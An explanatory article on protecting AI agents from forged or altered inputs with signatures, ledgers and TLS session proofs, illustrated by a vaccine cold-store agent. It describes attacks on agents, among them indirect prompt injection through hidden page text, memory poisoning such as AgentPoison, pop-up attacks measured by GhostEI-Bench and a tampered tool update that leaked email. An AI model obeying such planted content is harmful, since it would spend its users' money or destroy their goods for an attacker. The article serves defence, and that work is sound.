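# Using blockchains and cryptographic attestation to verify what AI agents perceive

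## How AI agents are deceived by their inputs, and the proposed defence

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking in information, choosing an action and carrying it out, usually through other software such as a browser, a payment system or the controls of a machine. In most current agents, a large language model, which is a system trained to continue text, chooses the actions. The agent's only access to the world is through inputs such as sensor readings, web pages, tool results, screenshots and messages from other agents. Each input is an observation, and the device, publisher, service or agent that produced it is its source. An attacker who can forge or alter observations can steer the agent without changing the model or the user's instructions.

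Several research groups and companies propose using cryptography to protect agents. Sources would sign their observations, a shared ledger would record them, and other witnesses would confirm or contradict them before the agent acted. The phrase "environmental credibility verification" refers to this family of proposals rather than to one standard design.

### The agent's loop

*AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into three parts: perception, which prepares the input; a "brain", which reasons and plans; and action, which calls external tools. The results of each action return as new input. In robots and vehicles, this loop runs through the physical world. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes sensors feeding a system whose motors then change what the sensors detect next.

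For agents that operate a screen, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, write one turn of the loop as a formula:

$a_t = M(p_s, p_u, s_t, H_t)$

Here $M$ is the model, $p_s$ the developer's standing instructions, $p_u$ the user's request, $s_t$ the screenshot at step $t$, and $H_t$ the list of actions so far, $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$. The developer controls $p_s$ and the user controls $p_u$, but anyone who can place something on the page controls part of $s_t$. Because each action joins the history and may change the next page, one false observation can distort every later step.

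An AI agent might manage a refrigerated warehouse for vaccines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. It reads a temperature sensor every minute and the supplier's web page once a day. The supplier is a separate company, and its page gives the storage range for each product and lists recalled batches. The agent can adjust the cooling, have a batch destroyed and pay for a replacement. If the sensor reports 12 °C, the agent turns up the cooling, and the next readings should fall.

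### How false inputs reach the agent

In 2024, Deng and colleagues observed that agent designs at the time assumed the outside entities an agent deals with were trustworthy. Newer agents still have this problem. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) list it as a structural cause of failure that agents do not verify whether tool outputs, web content, sensor data and messages are authentic, unaltered and reliable. They point out that an attacker doesn't need to give the agent any instructions, because false evidence is enough to make it plan competently around a fabricated situation.

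Sensor spoofing is the simplest case, and its two forms need different remedies. An attacker may send readings over the network in the sensor's name, so that the agent receives a steady 5 °C while the vaccines warm up. Or the attacker may change what an untampered sensor measures, for instance by taping an ice pack to it. Xu and colleagues describe an attack of this second kind, in which a working camera transmits genuine images of a roadside sign, and the sign triggers behaviour that the attacker had planted in the agent.

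Data can also change after an honest source has produced them, on the network, in a database or through another agent that passes them on. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, note that one agent's output may become another's instruction, evidence, memory or basis for payment, so an early change can spread through a chain of companies. Stored data are an attractive target because the agent uses them repeatedly. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' long-term memory and document collections that Xu and colleagues review, poisoning 0.1% of the stored data gave an average success rate above 80% and reduced normal performance by less than 1%. An attacker can plant new records without changing the old ones, so a check on each old record would find nothing wrong. The survey also mentions attackers who suppress what an agent can retrieve, which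 could keep a recall notice from reaching the cold store.

Indirect prompt injection is the placing of hostile instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its task. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content of a web page all enter the language model in one stream, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. A line on the supplier's page, perhaps invisible to human visitors, could direct any visiting agent to place an order. This is dangerous because the agent has permission to use the warehouse's bank account, which the attacker cannot access directly.

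Hostile content on a screen may be a pop-up window or a notification. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how often such attacks work, using 110 cases on emulated Android phones with 14 real apps. In 75 cases, a helper program makes a deceptive window or text message appear while the agent is working, for example just as it is about to enter sensitive data. In 24 cases the user's own request is harmful, and in 11 the phone already holds sensitive information that the agent should handle with care. A second language model judges each run. The main measure, the vulnerability rate, is the number of runs in which the attack wholly or partly succeeded, divided by the number of runs that remain after excluding those in which the agent failed merely for lack of skill.

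GPT-5 had a vulnerability rate of 16.43%, while the other models ranged from 40% to about 56%. These rates for 2025 models cover all 110 cases, including the most effective attacks, which were pop-ups and notifications. GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, which suggests that better models may be harder to fool. Having the same model deliberate more gave mixed results. Adding a self-reflection step lowered the rate of one GPT-5 variant from 41.67% to 34.62%, but turning on explicit reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 55% to 60%.

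The high success rates reported in older studies call for some caution. Many attacks rely on an image with small, calculated pixel changes, which an ordinary user uploads as, say, a product photo. Researchers had mostly tested such images on pages that stayed nearly the same. When Zhang and colleagues varied the image's position and surroundings, as happens on a real shopping site, the earlier attacks almost never succeeded. They then trained new images on simulated pages with constantly changing layouts, and these hijacked agents built on four openly available models. Their method assumes that the attacker can inspect the model's internals.

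### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

The proposed defence uses a few tools much older than AI agents. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Designers of these functions aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. A supplier that kept only the hash of yesterday's temperature log can therefore check whether the warehouse has since edited the log.

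A hash alone does not show who made the file. The source needs a digital signature to show that. The signature relies on two linked numbers: a private key that the source keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. The source's software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file and the key. Api3's *Attested data*, documentation from a project that supplies outside data to blockchains, ranks a signature from the source above one from a reputable intermediary, because an intermediary can vouch for passing the data on but not for producing them.

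Signatures can also travel inside larger messages. Suppose three sensors produce readings $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ with signatures $s_{D1}$, $s_{D2}$ and $s_{D3}$, and a gateway computes their average, $AGG$. In Api3's scheme the gateway assembles

$D_4 = D_1|s_{D1}|D_2|s_{D2}|D_3|s_{D3}|AGG$

and signs the whole, with the vertical bar as a separator. A reader can check every original reading and work out the average again, and so does not have to take the gateway's word for it.

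An attestation is a signed statement that some fact is true. A certificate is an attestation, signed by an authority the reader already trusts, that a public key belongs to, for example, the supplier's web address. Browsers check certificates whenever they open a secure site. This check relies on the authority to identify key owners correctly, because a certificate issued to an impostor also passes.

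A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers each keep an identical copy. New entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its block's hash and breaks the link to the next block, so anyone who does this must also get the other computers to accept the rewritten history. The computers agree on each new block by a common procedure, so no single operator decides what the ledger contains. Anyone can take part in Bitcoin, but a permissioned blockchain admits only approved organisations, which for the cold store might be the warehouse, the supplier, the carrier and an insurer. Because every participant stores every entry, a design may keep the observation elsewhere and write only its hash to the ledger, which is called anchoring.

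Some blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that all the computers execute and whose results they agree on. One such contract could release the carrier's fee once it has received signed readings between 2 and 8 °C for the whole journey. It would also release the fee if the sensor had been kept in a different refrigerator from the shipment, because the computers can agree on what was reported but cannot check whether it is true. This is known as the oracle problem.

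### Four questions about one observation

Verifying an observation can mean checking any of four separate things: where it came from, whether anyone has altered it, whether it is true, and whether it is safe to act on. Calling an input "verified" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies what was checked. An observation has authenticity if it comes from the source it names, and integrity if nobody has changed it since it was signed or recorded.

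Suppose the sensor in the cold store signs a reading of 5 °C. A valid signature shows that the reading came from the holder of that sensor's key and has not changed since it was signed. If there is an ice pack on the sensor, the reading is still wrong about the room's temperature. Even a correct reading may be a poor basis for action if the sensor hangs beside the cooling unit and the vaccines near the door have reached 11 °C.

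The supplier's web page can be genuine, unaltered and correct in every figure, and still carry a hostile instruction in a customer comment. Conversely, an unsigned message from a night guard saying that the door is open gives the agent no proof of origin or integrity, but it may well be true, and ignoring it could mean losing the whole stock.

Signatures help establish where data came from and whether it was altered, while a ledger helps establish only whether it was altered after being recorded. Neither settles the remaining questions of truth and safety. Zhu and colleagues, who advocate blockchains, concede that a blockchain cannot by itself determine whether retrieved information is truthful or whether a tool call is safe. An agent can usually obtain, at most, an estimate of how likely an observation is to be true given its source and what other sources report, known as a measure of credibility.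 Safety depends on the action as well as the data, so a doubtful reading may be enough reason to turn up the cooling for ten minutes but far from enough to destroy a batch.

### The defence in five steps

The proposals differ a good deal in their machinery, but their parts fit into a sequence of five steps.

1. Sign or notarise the observation. The sensor signs each reading with its own key. Where a source does not sign, as with most web pages, a notary can attest to what the source sent. The raw observation goes in, and an attestation of its origin comes out.
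2. Record it. The agent or the source writes the observation, or only its hash, to a ledger that the other parties can read. This fixes what the observation was at that point and exposes later edits.
3. Compare it with other witnesses. A second thermometer, the power consumption of the cooling unit or a different publisher may support the observation or contradict it. The result is an estimate of credibility.
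4. Decide whether to act. A rule weighs the evidence against the consequences of the action. Some designs place this rule outside the model, as a provenance gate, which allows or blocks an action according to where the data behind it came from.
5. Revoke sources that prove bad. The parties withdraw the certificate of a faulty or captured sensor, so that its signature no longer counts.

The first two steps can miss an attack that happens before a reading is signed. The sensor with the ice pack will sign its false reading, and the ledger will store it unchanged. Only the third step might expose it, and only if the ice pack does not affect the other witnesses too.

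The proposed defences emphasise different steps. *TrustRAG* (2026) concerns systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. Committees of validators score each document's credibility, a blockchain records the combined score, and the system ranks documents by both relevance and credibility. This approach consists mainly of recording and comparing. Guaranteeing that the model's answer is correct and defending against prompt injection are outside the paper's scope. *πCreds* (2026) is closer to notarisation. It describes credentials that a verifier accepts only if they reflect a faithful run of a specified language model on data from approved sources. The credentials do not guarantee that the model drew the right conclusion.

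*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) proposes that agents check a signed credential on a piece of data before reasoning with it, attach proofs to their reasoning and keep signed logs of what they did. According to the paper, these measures should reduce both spoofing and hallucination, a model's habit of producing plausible falsehoods. The claim about spoofing is easier to accept than the one about hallucination. A signature can prove that nobody edited a chain of reasoning afterwards, but it will be just as valid if the model reasoned badly from authentic data.

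### The case for evidence that everyone can check

The argument for using blockchains and cryptographic attestation starts from the fact that agents can have different owners. Inside one company, an administrator can decide which sensors to trust, hand out passwords and keep the logs. Zhu and colleagues describe agents from different developers and owners that find one another, exchange data and pay for services with no common identity provider, access policy, audit mechanism or reputation system. No participant has reason to accept another's records as final. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, notes that an operator can change its own logs of agents' actions and that no outside party vouches for them.

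If vaccines spoil in a warehouse, the warehouse can produce a temperature log that shows 5 °C throughout, but the supplier and the insurer have reason to doubt a log that the warehouse wrote. If the sensor signed its readings and all three parties held a ledger of their hashes, each could check the readings without the warehouse's permission. The case for a shared ledger would be much weaker if one company owned the sensor, the warehouse and the vaccines and answered to nobody else.

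The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre that published its launch post on 9 November 2026, argues for cryptographic proofs between agents that have never dealt with each other. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. The supplier's agent replies that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound, but the buyer's agent cannot check these claims because the supporting records are confidential. Human auditors check such claims today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It hypothesises that cryptographic proofs would let agents reach agreements where humans, or AI without cryptography, would not.

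Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, explains how cryptography, which proves relations between numbers, could prove claims about the physical world by building on indirect facts. To show that its steel is low-carbon, a company could prove that its list of bank transactions is genuine and tie each payment to an invoice, showing that it bought renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke. It would also have to prove that it was not reselling another producer's steel. Signed sensor data, authenticated emails and digital certificates could also serve as evidence. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement holds without revealing the data behind it, would then combine the evidence and keep the company's accounts private.

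The scheme still depends on trust. The evidence Kleppmann lists includes trusted sensors, certification bodies and a bank whose certificate the buyer must believe, although CCTI speaks of verifying claims without trusted intermediaries. Under the scheme, however, trust rests on several named sources whose statements can be checked against one another. The project has not yet shown that this is enough. It has £2.4 million in initial funding from ARIA and plans to use prototypes built on language models to measure how far cryptographic protocols help agents reach agreement when they do not trust each other. According to ARIA's own thesis, programmable cryptography, which includes such proofs, is not yet practical for many applications, while secure hardware is already practical but offers weaker guarantees.

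Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, offers a more openly pro-blockchain version. In *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, published in *Fortune*, Roberts (2026) reports her view that human supervision will not keep up once agents carry out trillions of transactions, so machines will have to monitor machines. Wang objects both to leaving that task to the AI companies, which she sums up as "trust me, bro", and to giving it to a single outside evaluator. The society instead proposes "proof of control", under which agents would have to prove that they are authorised to do what they are doing and would be unable to falsify their own logs. The tools would include distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs.

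Roberts acknowledges that the plan may look self-serving because so many of the society's members come from the blockchain business, but points to an advisory board that includes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a first version of the standard housed at the Linux Foundation. For the cold store, proof of control would show that the agent had authority to destroy a batch and that the record of the destruction is intact. It would not cover the temperature reading that prompted the order.

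## Signing an observation at the sensor or the publisher

A source that signs its own observations protects them through any gateways, networks and databases between it and the agent. How much this protects the agent depends on what the signed message contains and how carefully the receiver checks it.

### How a sensor signs a reading

The cold-store sensor needs a private key that nobody can copy. Manufacturers can build in a security chip that generates the key internally and has no command for exporting it. The rest of the sensor can only send data to the chip and get a signature back. During installation, an authority that the agent trusts issues a certificate linking the matching public key to, say, sensor 17 in the cold store.

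For each reading, the sensor assembles a message

$m = (d, t, c, v)$

where $d$ is the identity of the device, $t$ the time, $c$ a counter that goes up by one with every message, and $v$ the measured temperature. The chip then computes the signature

$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k, H(m))$

from the private key $k$ and the hash $H(m)$, and the sensor sends $m$, $\sigma$ and its certificate. Because the signature covers all four fields, an attacker cannot keep the temperature and change the time, or pass off a reading from one room as a reading from another.

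On arrival, ordinary software makes four checks before the language model sees the reading:

1. Certificate: a trusted authority signed it, it has not expired, and it names sensor 17.
2. Revocation: the authority has not withdrawn it.
3. Signature: $\sigma$ matches the message and the sensor's public key.
4. Freshness: the message is new.

The fourth check is needed because a signature stays valid when someone sends the same message twice. Suppose that on Tuesday at 14:00 the sensor signs a reading of 5 °C with counter 4,182, and an attacker on the network records it. On Friday at 14:00 the attacker cuts off the sensor, lets the room warm up and sends Tuesday's message again. This is a replay. The sensor has sent a message every minute for three days, so the last counter the agent's software accepted was 8,502. It accepts a new message only if

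$c > c_{last}$

and therefore rejects 4,182. The attacker cannot change the number to 8,503 without invalidating the signature.

A counter does not catch every delay. An attacker who intercepts Friday's readings before they arrive can release them an hour late, one a minute, and each will have a higher number than the one before. The agent would then manage the room based on conditions an hour earlier. It can detect the delay from the signed time if it and the sensor both have reliable clocks. If they don't, the agent can send the sensor a random number it has never used before, called a nonce, and accept only a signed reply that contains it. No message recorded before the request can contain the right number. Nonces require a two-way connection, however, so they don't suit sources that broadcast to everyone. An attacker can also block all messages, so the software has to treat silence as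 a fault.

Revocation is the weakest of the four checks in practice. APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that an authority revokes a certificate by adding it to a signed list, which leaves the certificate itself unchanged. The receiver therefore has to look up whether the sensor's certificate has been revoked. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, these lists can grow to several megabytes. Browsers can instead ask the authority about a single certificate, but this reveals part of the user's browsing history and can delay a page by 15 seconds if no answer comes. These requests failed so often that browsers accepted the certificate whenever they got no reply, which Mozilla criticizes because the check then fails when it is most needed.

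The cold-store agent faces the same dilemma. If it accepts readings when it cannot reach the list of revoked keys, someone with a stolen key can get false readings accepted by blocking the list. If it refuses them, blocking the list stops the agent from using its own sensor. Downloading a fresh list every day would be a compromise, since a revoked key would remain usable for at most a day.

### Photographs and video

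Camera makers and software companies sign media under *Content Credentials*, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard defines a package called a manifest, which holds statements, called assertions, about matters such as the capture device or later edits. The manifest also holds a claim that gathers the assertions and a signature on that claim. The assertions include a hash of the content, so a manifest copied onto a different picture fails verification. Editing software can add its own manifest, which extends the history.

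A viewer's trust in a signed picture depends on who signed it. C2PA (2025) describes a list of trusted signers and a second list of trusted time-stamp authorities, services that sign a hash together with the current time. A time-stamp lets someone check years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. If a camera was offline, another program can add the time-stamp afterwards, according to C2PA's implementation guidance. A time-stamp added this way proves only that the picture existed when the time-stamp was made, and the picture may be much older.

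Manufacturers handle the keys differently. Leica puts a dedicated chip in the camera, while Nikon had owners load a certificate through its cloud service, as The Phoblographer reported. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution requires a $24.99 annual licence and, as of December 2026, covers still images but not video. Google's Pixel phones also sign pictures under the standard, though most pictures online still carry no signature.

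In September 2026 Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, a rival to the C2PA approach. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA attaches its record after capture, so viewers can miss a failure anywhere in the editing chain. In Apple's design, the camera sensor signs the pixel data, producing a "digital negative". Apple's servers develop the negative into a viewable picture, using software that outside experts can inspect, and Apple signs the result. The public signature therefore does not identify the photographer or the phone. The feature is opt-in and limited to the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

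Apple's treatment of time would also suit other sensors. In the passages that Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes from the company's paper, the phone fetches a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. It puts this token into the signed data of any photo it takes, and requests a second one after the capture. The photo must then date from between the two:

$t_1 \le t_{capture} \le t_2$

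The earlier token works much like a nonce, since nobody could have included it before Apple issued it. A temperature sensor could bracket its readings the same way without relying on its own clock.

Signing can also defend a true observation against denial. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Gregory welcomes Apple's feature but notes that it leaves questions open. Signing helps an agent in a similar way, because a warehouse would find it harder to disown a signed picture of its open cold-store door than an unsigned one.

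### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver, such as the tracker on a truck delivering vaccines, needs to know where each satellite is and how long its signal took to arrive. The satellites broadcast their orbits and clock corrections as data, and a forger with a radio transmitter can broadcast false data in their place. Galileo, the European Union's system, authenticates these data through its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, published by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo, describes it as the first such system to offer authentication globally in its open service.

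The satellites' data channel is too slow for a full digital signature on every message, so OSNMA attaches short authentication tags and reveals the keys to them late. The operator prepares a long chain of keys in which each key is the hash of the next. In simplified form,

$K_{i-1} = H(K_i)$

The operator signs the first key, $K_0$, with an ordinary digital signature. During a 30-second period, the satellites broadcast navigation data with tags computed from the data and a key $K_i$ that is still secret. They release $K_i$ in the following period. The receiver hashes the released key repeatedly until it reaches $K_0$, which proves that the key belongs to the chain, and then recomputes the tags. A forger would need $K_i$ before its release but could not work it out from the earlier keys, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

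Once the satellites have released a key, anyone can make valid tags with it. The receiver therefore needs a separate clock, accurate to within about 30 seconds, to reject tags that arrive after their key is public. This check takes the place of the counter in the cold store.

The operator holds the secret keys, and receivers can get the public material and certificates from the website described in European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. A receiver without OSNMA support ignores the tags and gains nothing from them. In July 2026, European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announced plans to authenticate more of Galileo's data and the navigation data that American GPS satellites broadcast.

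Authentication that arrives half a minute late does little harm to a truck, because orbit data change slowly. But a protection relay in a power grid, an example from *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), works on a 4-millisecond cycle, which rules out any check in the control loop that must first gather 15 to 20 seconds of signal.

### Messages between vehicles

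Cars with short-range radios can broadcast their position, speed, heading and braking to nearby vehicles up to ten times a second. The US message format includes a counter that runs from 0 to 127 and then restarts. The counter can reveal lost messages, but because its values repeat, it cannot prevent replays by itself. Under the security standard, IEEE 1609.2, the vehicle therefore signs each message together with its creation time, and receivers discard messages that are too old.

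Each vehicle holds its own private keys, but a permanent certificate would let anyone with a roadside antenna track the car. Certificate authorities therefore issue short-lived certificates that do not name the vehicle. The American design provides 20 for each week, and the car switches between them. A receiver learns that a message came from an enrolled vehicle but not which one, much as Apple's signature shows that a picture came from an iPhone without showing which one.

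This makes revocation harder, because one misbehaving car has many certificates that look unrelated. In the American design, the authority publishes a secret value that lets receivers recognise all of that car's current certificates. Europe relies mainly on refusing to issue the car new certificates, so its supply runs out.

Volkswagen began fitting the radios to the Golf in 2019, but most carmakers elsewhere have not adopted them. The US road safety agency proposed making them compulsory in 2017 and withdrew the plan in 2023. Even if every car had one, an enrolled vehicle could sign a false position, so researchers add statistical checks on whether a message is plausible.

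### Text and data that an agent reads

Text is harder to sign usefully than a photograph because an agent seldom keeps the original file. A browsing tool extracts a few paragraphs from the supplier's page and passes them to the model, and a signature on the whole page doesn't match the extract. Attaching credentials in the standard way is also difficult, because C2PA's guidance treats text and XML, a common format for structured data, as files that cannot contain a manifest. The publisher can store the manifest separately and send a pointer to it with the page, but a tool that copies only the words loses the pointer.

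One solution is to sign fragments. The supplier hashes each fragment separately and signs the list of hashes:

$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k, H(f_1)|H(f_2)|\dots|H(f_n))$

An agent that receives only fragment $f_3$, the list and the signature can check that $f_3$ is on the list. The supplier would sign its own storage instructions and recall notices but not customer comments, so a hostile comment would reach the agent without a valid signature.

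A safe fragment is a complete statement that includes the product, the temperature range, the date of issue and an expiry date. If "Store between 2 and 8 °C" is signed on its own, an attacker can place it beside the name of a different product. The expiry date limits replays, in which an attacker serves old storage instructions with a valid signature.

A verifiable credential, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), names its issuer and subject, contains claims about that subject, and can state how long it is valid and where to check whether it has been revoked. W3C made version 2.0 of the format a recommendation in May 2025. For media, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* lets a person or organisation sign selected statements in a C2PA manifest, independently of the software that signed the manifest. The supplier's head of quality could endorse a storage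 label this way, so the agent would not have to rely only on the publishing software.

The signing keys belong to the publisher or to whoever makes the statement. Formats for signing are ready. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* suggested in 2025 that agents verify fragments before reasoning with them, but such agents remain largely a proposal. The checks also have to run outside the model, because a web page can contain the words "signature verified", and a model that takes its evidence from the text might believe them.

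Signing software has a related limit, because a publisher that turns hostile can sign a harmful version as validly as the harmless ones. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services, and the guidance that Hatami and colleagues review recommends signed components. The same survey mentions an update to one such tool that secretly sent an attacker a copy of every email it handled.

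### False observations with valid signatures

Just as an ice pack can make the cold-store sensor read too low, a hair dryer can make it read too high. If someone warms the probe to 12 °C, the chip signs that reading with the correct time and the next counter. The agent then turns up the cooling and may freeze the vaccines, which ruins many kinds. Strong radio interference can have a similar effect without anyone touching the sensor, by disturbing the wire between the probe and the chip. Moving the signing closer to the sensing element, as Apple has done in its camera, shortens the path that an attacker can tamper with, but it can't prevent manipulation of the sensor's surroundings.

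Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can produce physically consistent thermal readings and laser scans that get past standard anomaly detectors. Signing defeats this fake data if the attacker sends it over the network without a key, but not if the attacker can reproduce it physically in front of the sensor.

For cameras, the easiest way to do that is to photograph a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's scheme within days. Apple promises only that the image is a real photograph taken by a real iPhone sensor within a certain period, not that the event it shows happened. A photograph of a screen fits that description.

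Sony partly addresses this with a depth check, which can establish that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display. Forgery then takes more work, but a staged scene also has depth. Sony says its reports verify how a photo was produced, not whether claims about what it shows are true. An agent inspecting a delivery could receive a signed photo that passes the depth check but shows undamaged boxes from a different shipment.

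A dishonest carrier could deceive a truck's tracker without forging anything, by picking up Galileo's signals with an antenna at the warehouse and rebroadcasting them beside the tracker, many kilometres away. The tracker would then calculate the position of the warehouse antenna. OSNMA would not detect the relay, because the data is authentic and the added delay is well within its 30-second allowance. OSNMA protects the content of the message but not the signals' arrival times, which also determine the position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a coming service that will authenticate the ranging signal as well. This should make signals much harder to fabricate, but a relay repeats genuine ones, so a receiver would still need other evidence, such as an accurate clock or a motion sensor.

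Attackers can also obtain a key, or a device that will use the key for them. The security chip protects the key well against copying but poorly against misuse. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed this in August 2026 on Google's Pixel phones, whose camera app had the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. The private key never left the chip, but once an attacker controlled the phone's operating system, the chip would sign whatever data that system submitted. Buchanan obtained valid credentials for an AI-generated image this way. YouTube also labelled a forged video as captured with a camera, but the label disappeared after publication.

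Before issuing keys, Google requires a phone to attest that its startup protection is on, that it runs the manufacturer's software and that its security updates are current. Buchanan argues that a break-in through a software flaw can leave all three unchanged. Updates can close such flaws, but some of the attacks exploit hardware weaknesses in phones already sold. Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is broken beyond realistic repair. That is a strong verdict, since the system still stops casual forgers, but the demonstration refutes the assumption that a key locked in hardware signs only what the camera captured.

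### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update for its Z6III camera that added C2PA signing. Nikon had aimed the service at news organisations and others whose work demands high trust. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way round it. One of the camera's modes combines several exposures into a single picture, and Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether the starting image was authentic before signing the result. Horshack first used this to get a signature on a picture from a camera without the signing feature. Later the camera signed an exact copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

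No one had broken the cryptography or stolen a key. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported the next day. The suspension kept new users from obtaining certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. Later that month Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their proof of provenance along with the forger, because Nikon could not tell the genuine signatures from the others.

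Even then, checking tools kept approving the forged pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the standard software could look up revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, the software rejected the forgeries. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check the default, and said Nikon had done all it could. heise's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

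Nikon has limited the damage but has not fully fixed the problem. It promised by email to announce when the service would resume, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026, almost a year later, that the service was still disabled. Apple's scheme can revoke more selectively, either a single photo or all photos from one sensor, which would spare other users. Its revocation also works only if the person or program looking at the picture checks for it.

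### Which questions a valid signature answers

A valid signature is strong evidence of an observation's integrity but weaker evidence of its origin. It ties the message to a key, and the freshness check can tie it to a period, but linking the key to the sensor depends on all the hardware and software between them. That link failed on the Pixel phones and the Nikon camera. A signature also doesn't establish whether the observation is true or safe.

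Signing still stops someone on the network from inventing readings for a thousand cold stores at once. The attacker must instead visit each store and heat its sensor, or find a flaw in the signing device. A flaw is the greater danger for a large operator, since every sensor of the same model may share it.

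## Proving what a website sent

Few websites sign their text, so an agent's only evidence of where a page came from is usually the encrypted connection over which it arrived. The connection is good evidence for the agent, but the agent cannot pass this evidence on to anyone else.

### Why an encrypted session convinces only the visitor

Most websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. A session begins with a handshake, in which the site presents its certificate and signs part of the exchange. This shows the visitor's software that it has reached the holder of the domain. The two sides then compute the same secret keys, which they use to encrypt the data and to attach a short tag to each piece, or record:

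$t = \mathrm{MAC}(k, r)$

Here $r$ is the record, $k$ is a key that both sides hold, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The visitor's software recomputes the tag. If it matches, the record must have come from the site, because only the site and the visitor hold $k$, and the visitor did not write the record.

An outsider cannot draw the same conclusion, because the visitor also holds $k$ and could have invented a page and computed valid tags for it. The site's signature doesn't help either, since it covers the handshake, not the page. TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds proofs of web sessions, wrote in *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (June 2026) that the record of a session someone ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot.

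Websites could solve this by signing what they send. A proposed extension called TLS-N would let them do so, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that every site would have to upgrade its software. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) also points out that a site that signs data can decide which data its users can prove to others. The three remedies below require no changes to websites.

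### When an agent needs such a proof

The cold-store agent opens the supplier's public page itself once a day. Its software checks the certificate and the tags, so the agent needs no further proof of which domain the page came from. When the data come through another agent, a tool or a relay, the agent's secure connection is only to that intermediary, and it has to trust the intermediary's account of what the website sent.

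Suppose the supplier publishes some recall notices only on a page behind a login. The carrier has an account and the warehouse does not. The carrier's agent reports that the supplier has recalled batch 4471 and that the warehouse should destroy it. The notice may be real, but if the carrier let the batch get warm on the road, a false recall would help it by destroying the evidence. The warehouse's agent needs to know whether the supplier's site sent that notice, and the carrier does not want to hand over its password.

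If the notice were public, the agent could open the page itself, which takes less work than any proof. A proof is useful when the page needs a login or has since changed, or when someone else, such as the insurer, wants to check later what the agent relied on.

### Splitting the session key

The first remedy keeps the carrier from holding the whole key while the page arrives. Dan Smidt proposed the idea on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, as a way for traders to prove that a bank transfer had happened. According to TLSNotary's own history, its original version stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2. DECO showed in 2019 how to do this for versions 1.2 and 1.3, and developers began reviving TLSNotary in 2022 with support from the Ethereum Foundation.

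The carrier's software is the prover, and the warehouse's software is the verifier. They use multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result from their secrets without revealing those secrets to each other.

1. Handshake. The prover connects to the supplier's site, and the two programs jointly carry out the visitor's half of the handshake. In simplified form, each ends up with one share of the key, $k = k_P \oplus k_V$, where $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit. The site sees one ordinary visitor.
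2. Request. The programs jointly encrypt the request for the page. The password is in it, but the verifier learns only the encrypted version.
3. Response. The site sends the encrypted page. The prover commits to it, meaning that it fixes the content in a form it cannot change later, before it could have forged anything. A forged record would need a valid tag, and the prover cannot compute one from $k_P$ alone.
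4. Disclosure. The prover reveals the domain and the passages it chooses, with a zero-knowledge proof that they match what it committed to.

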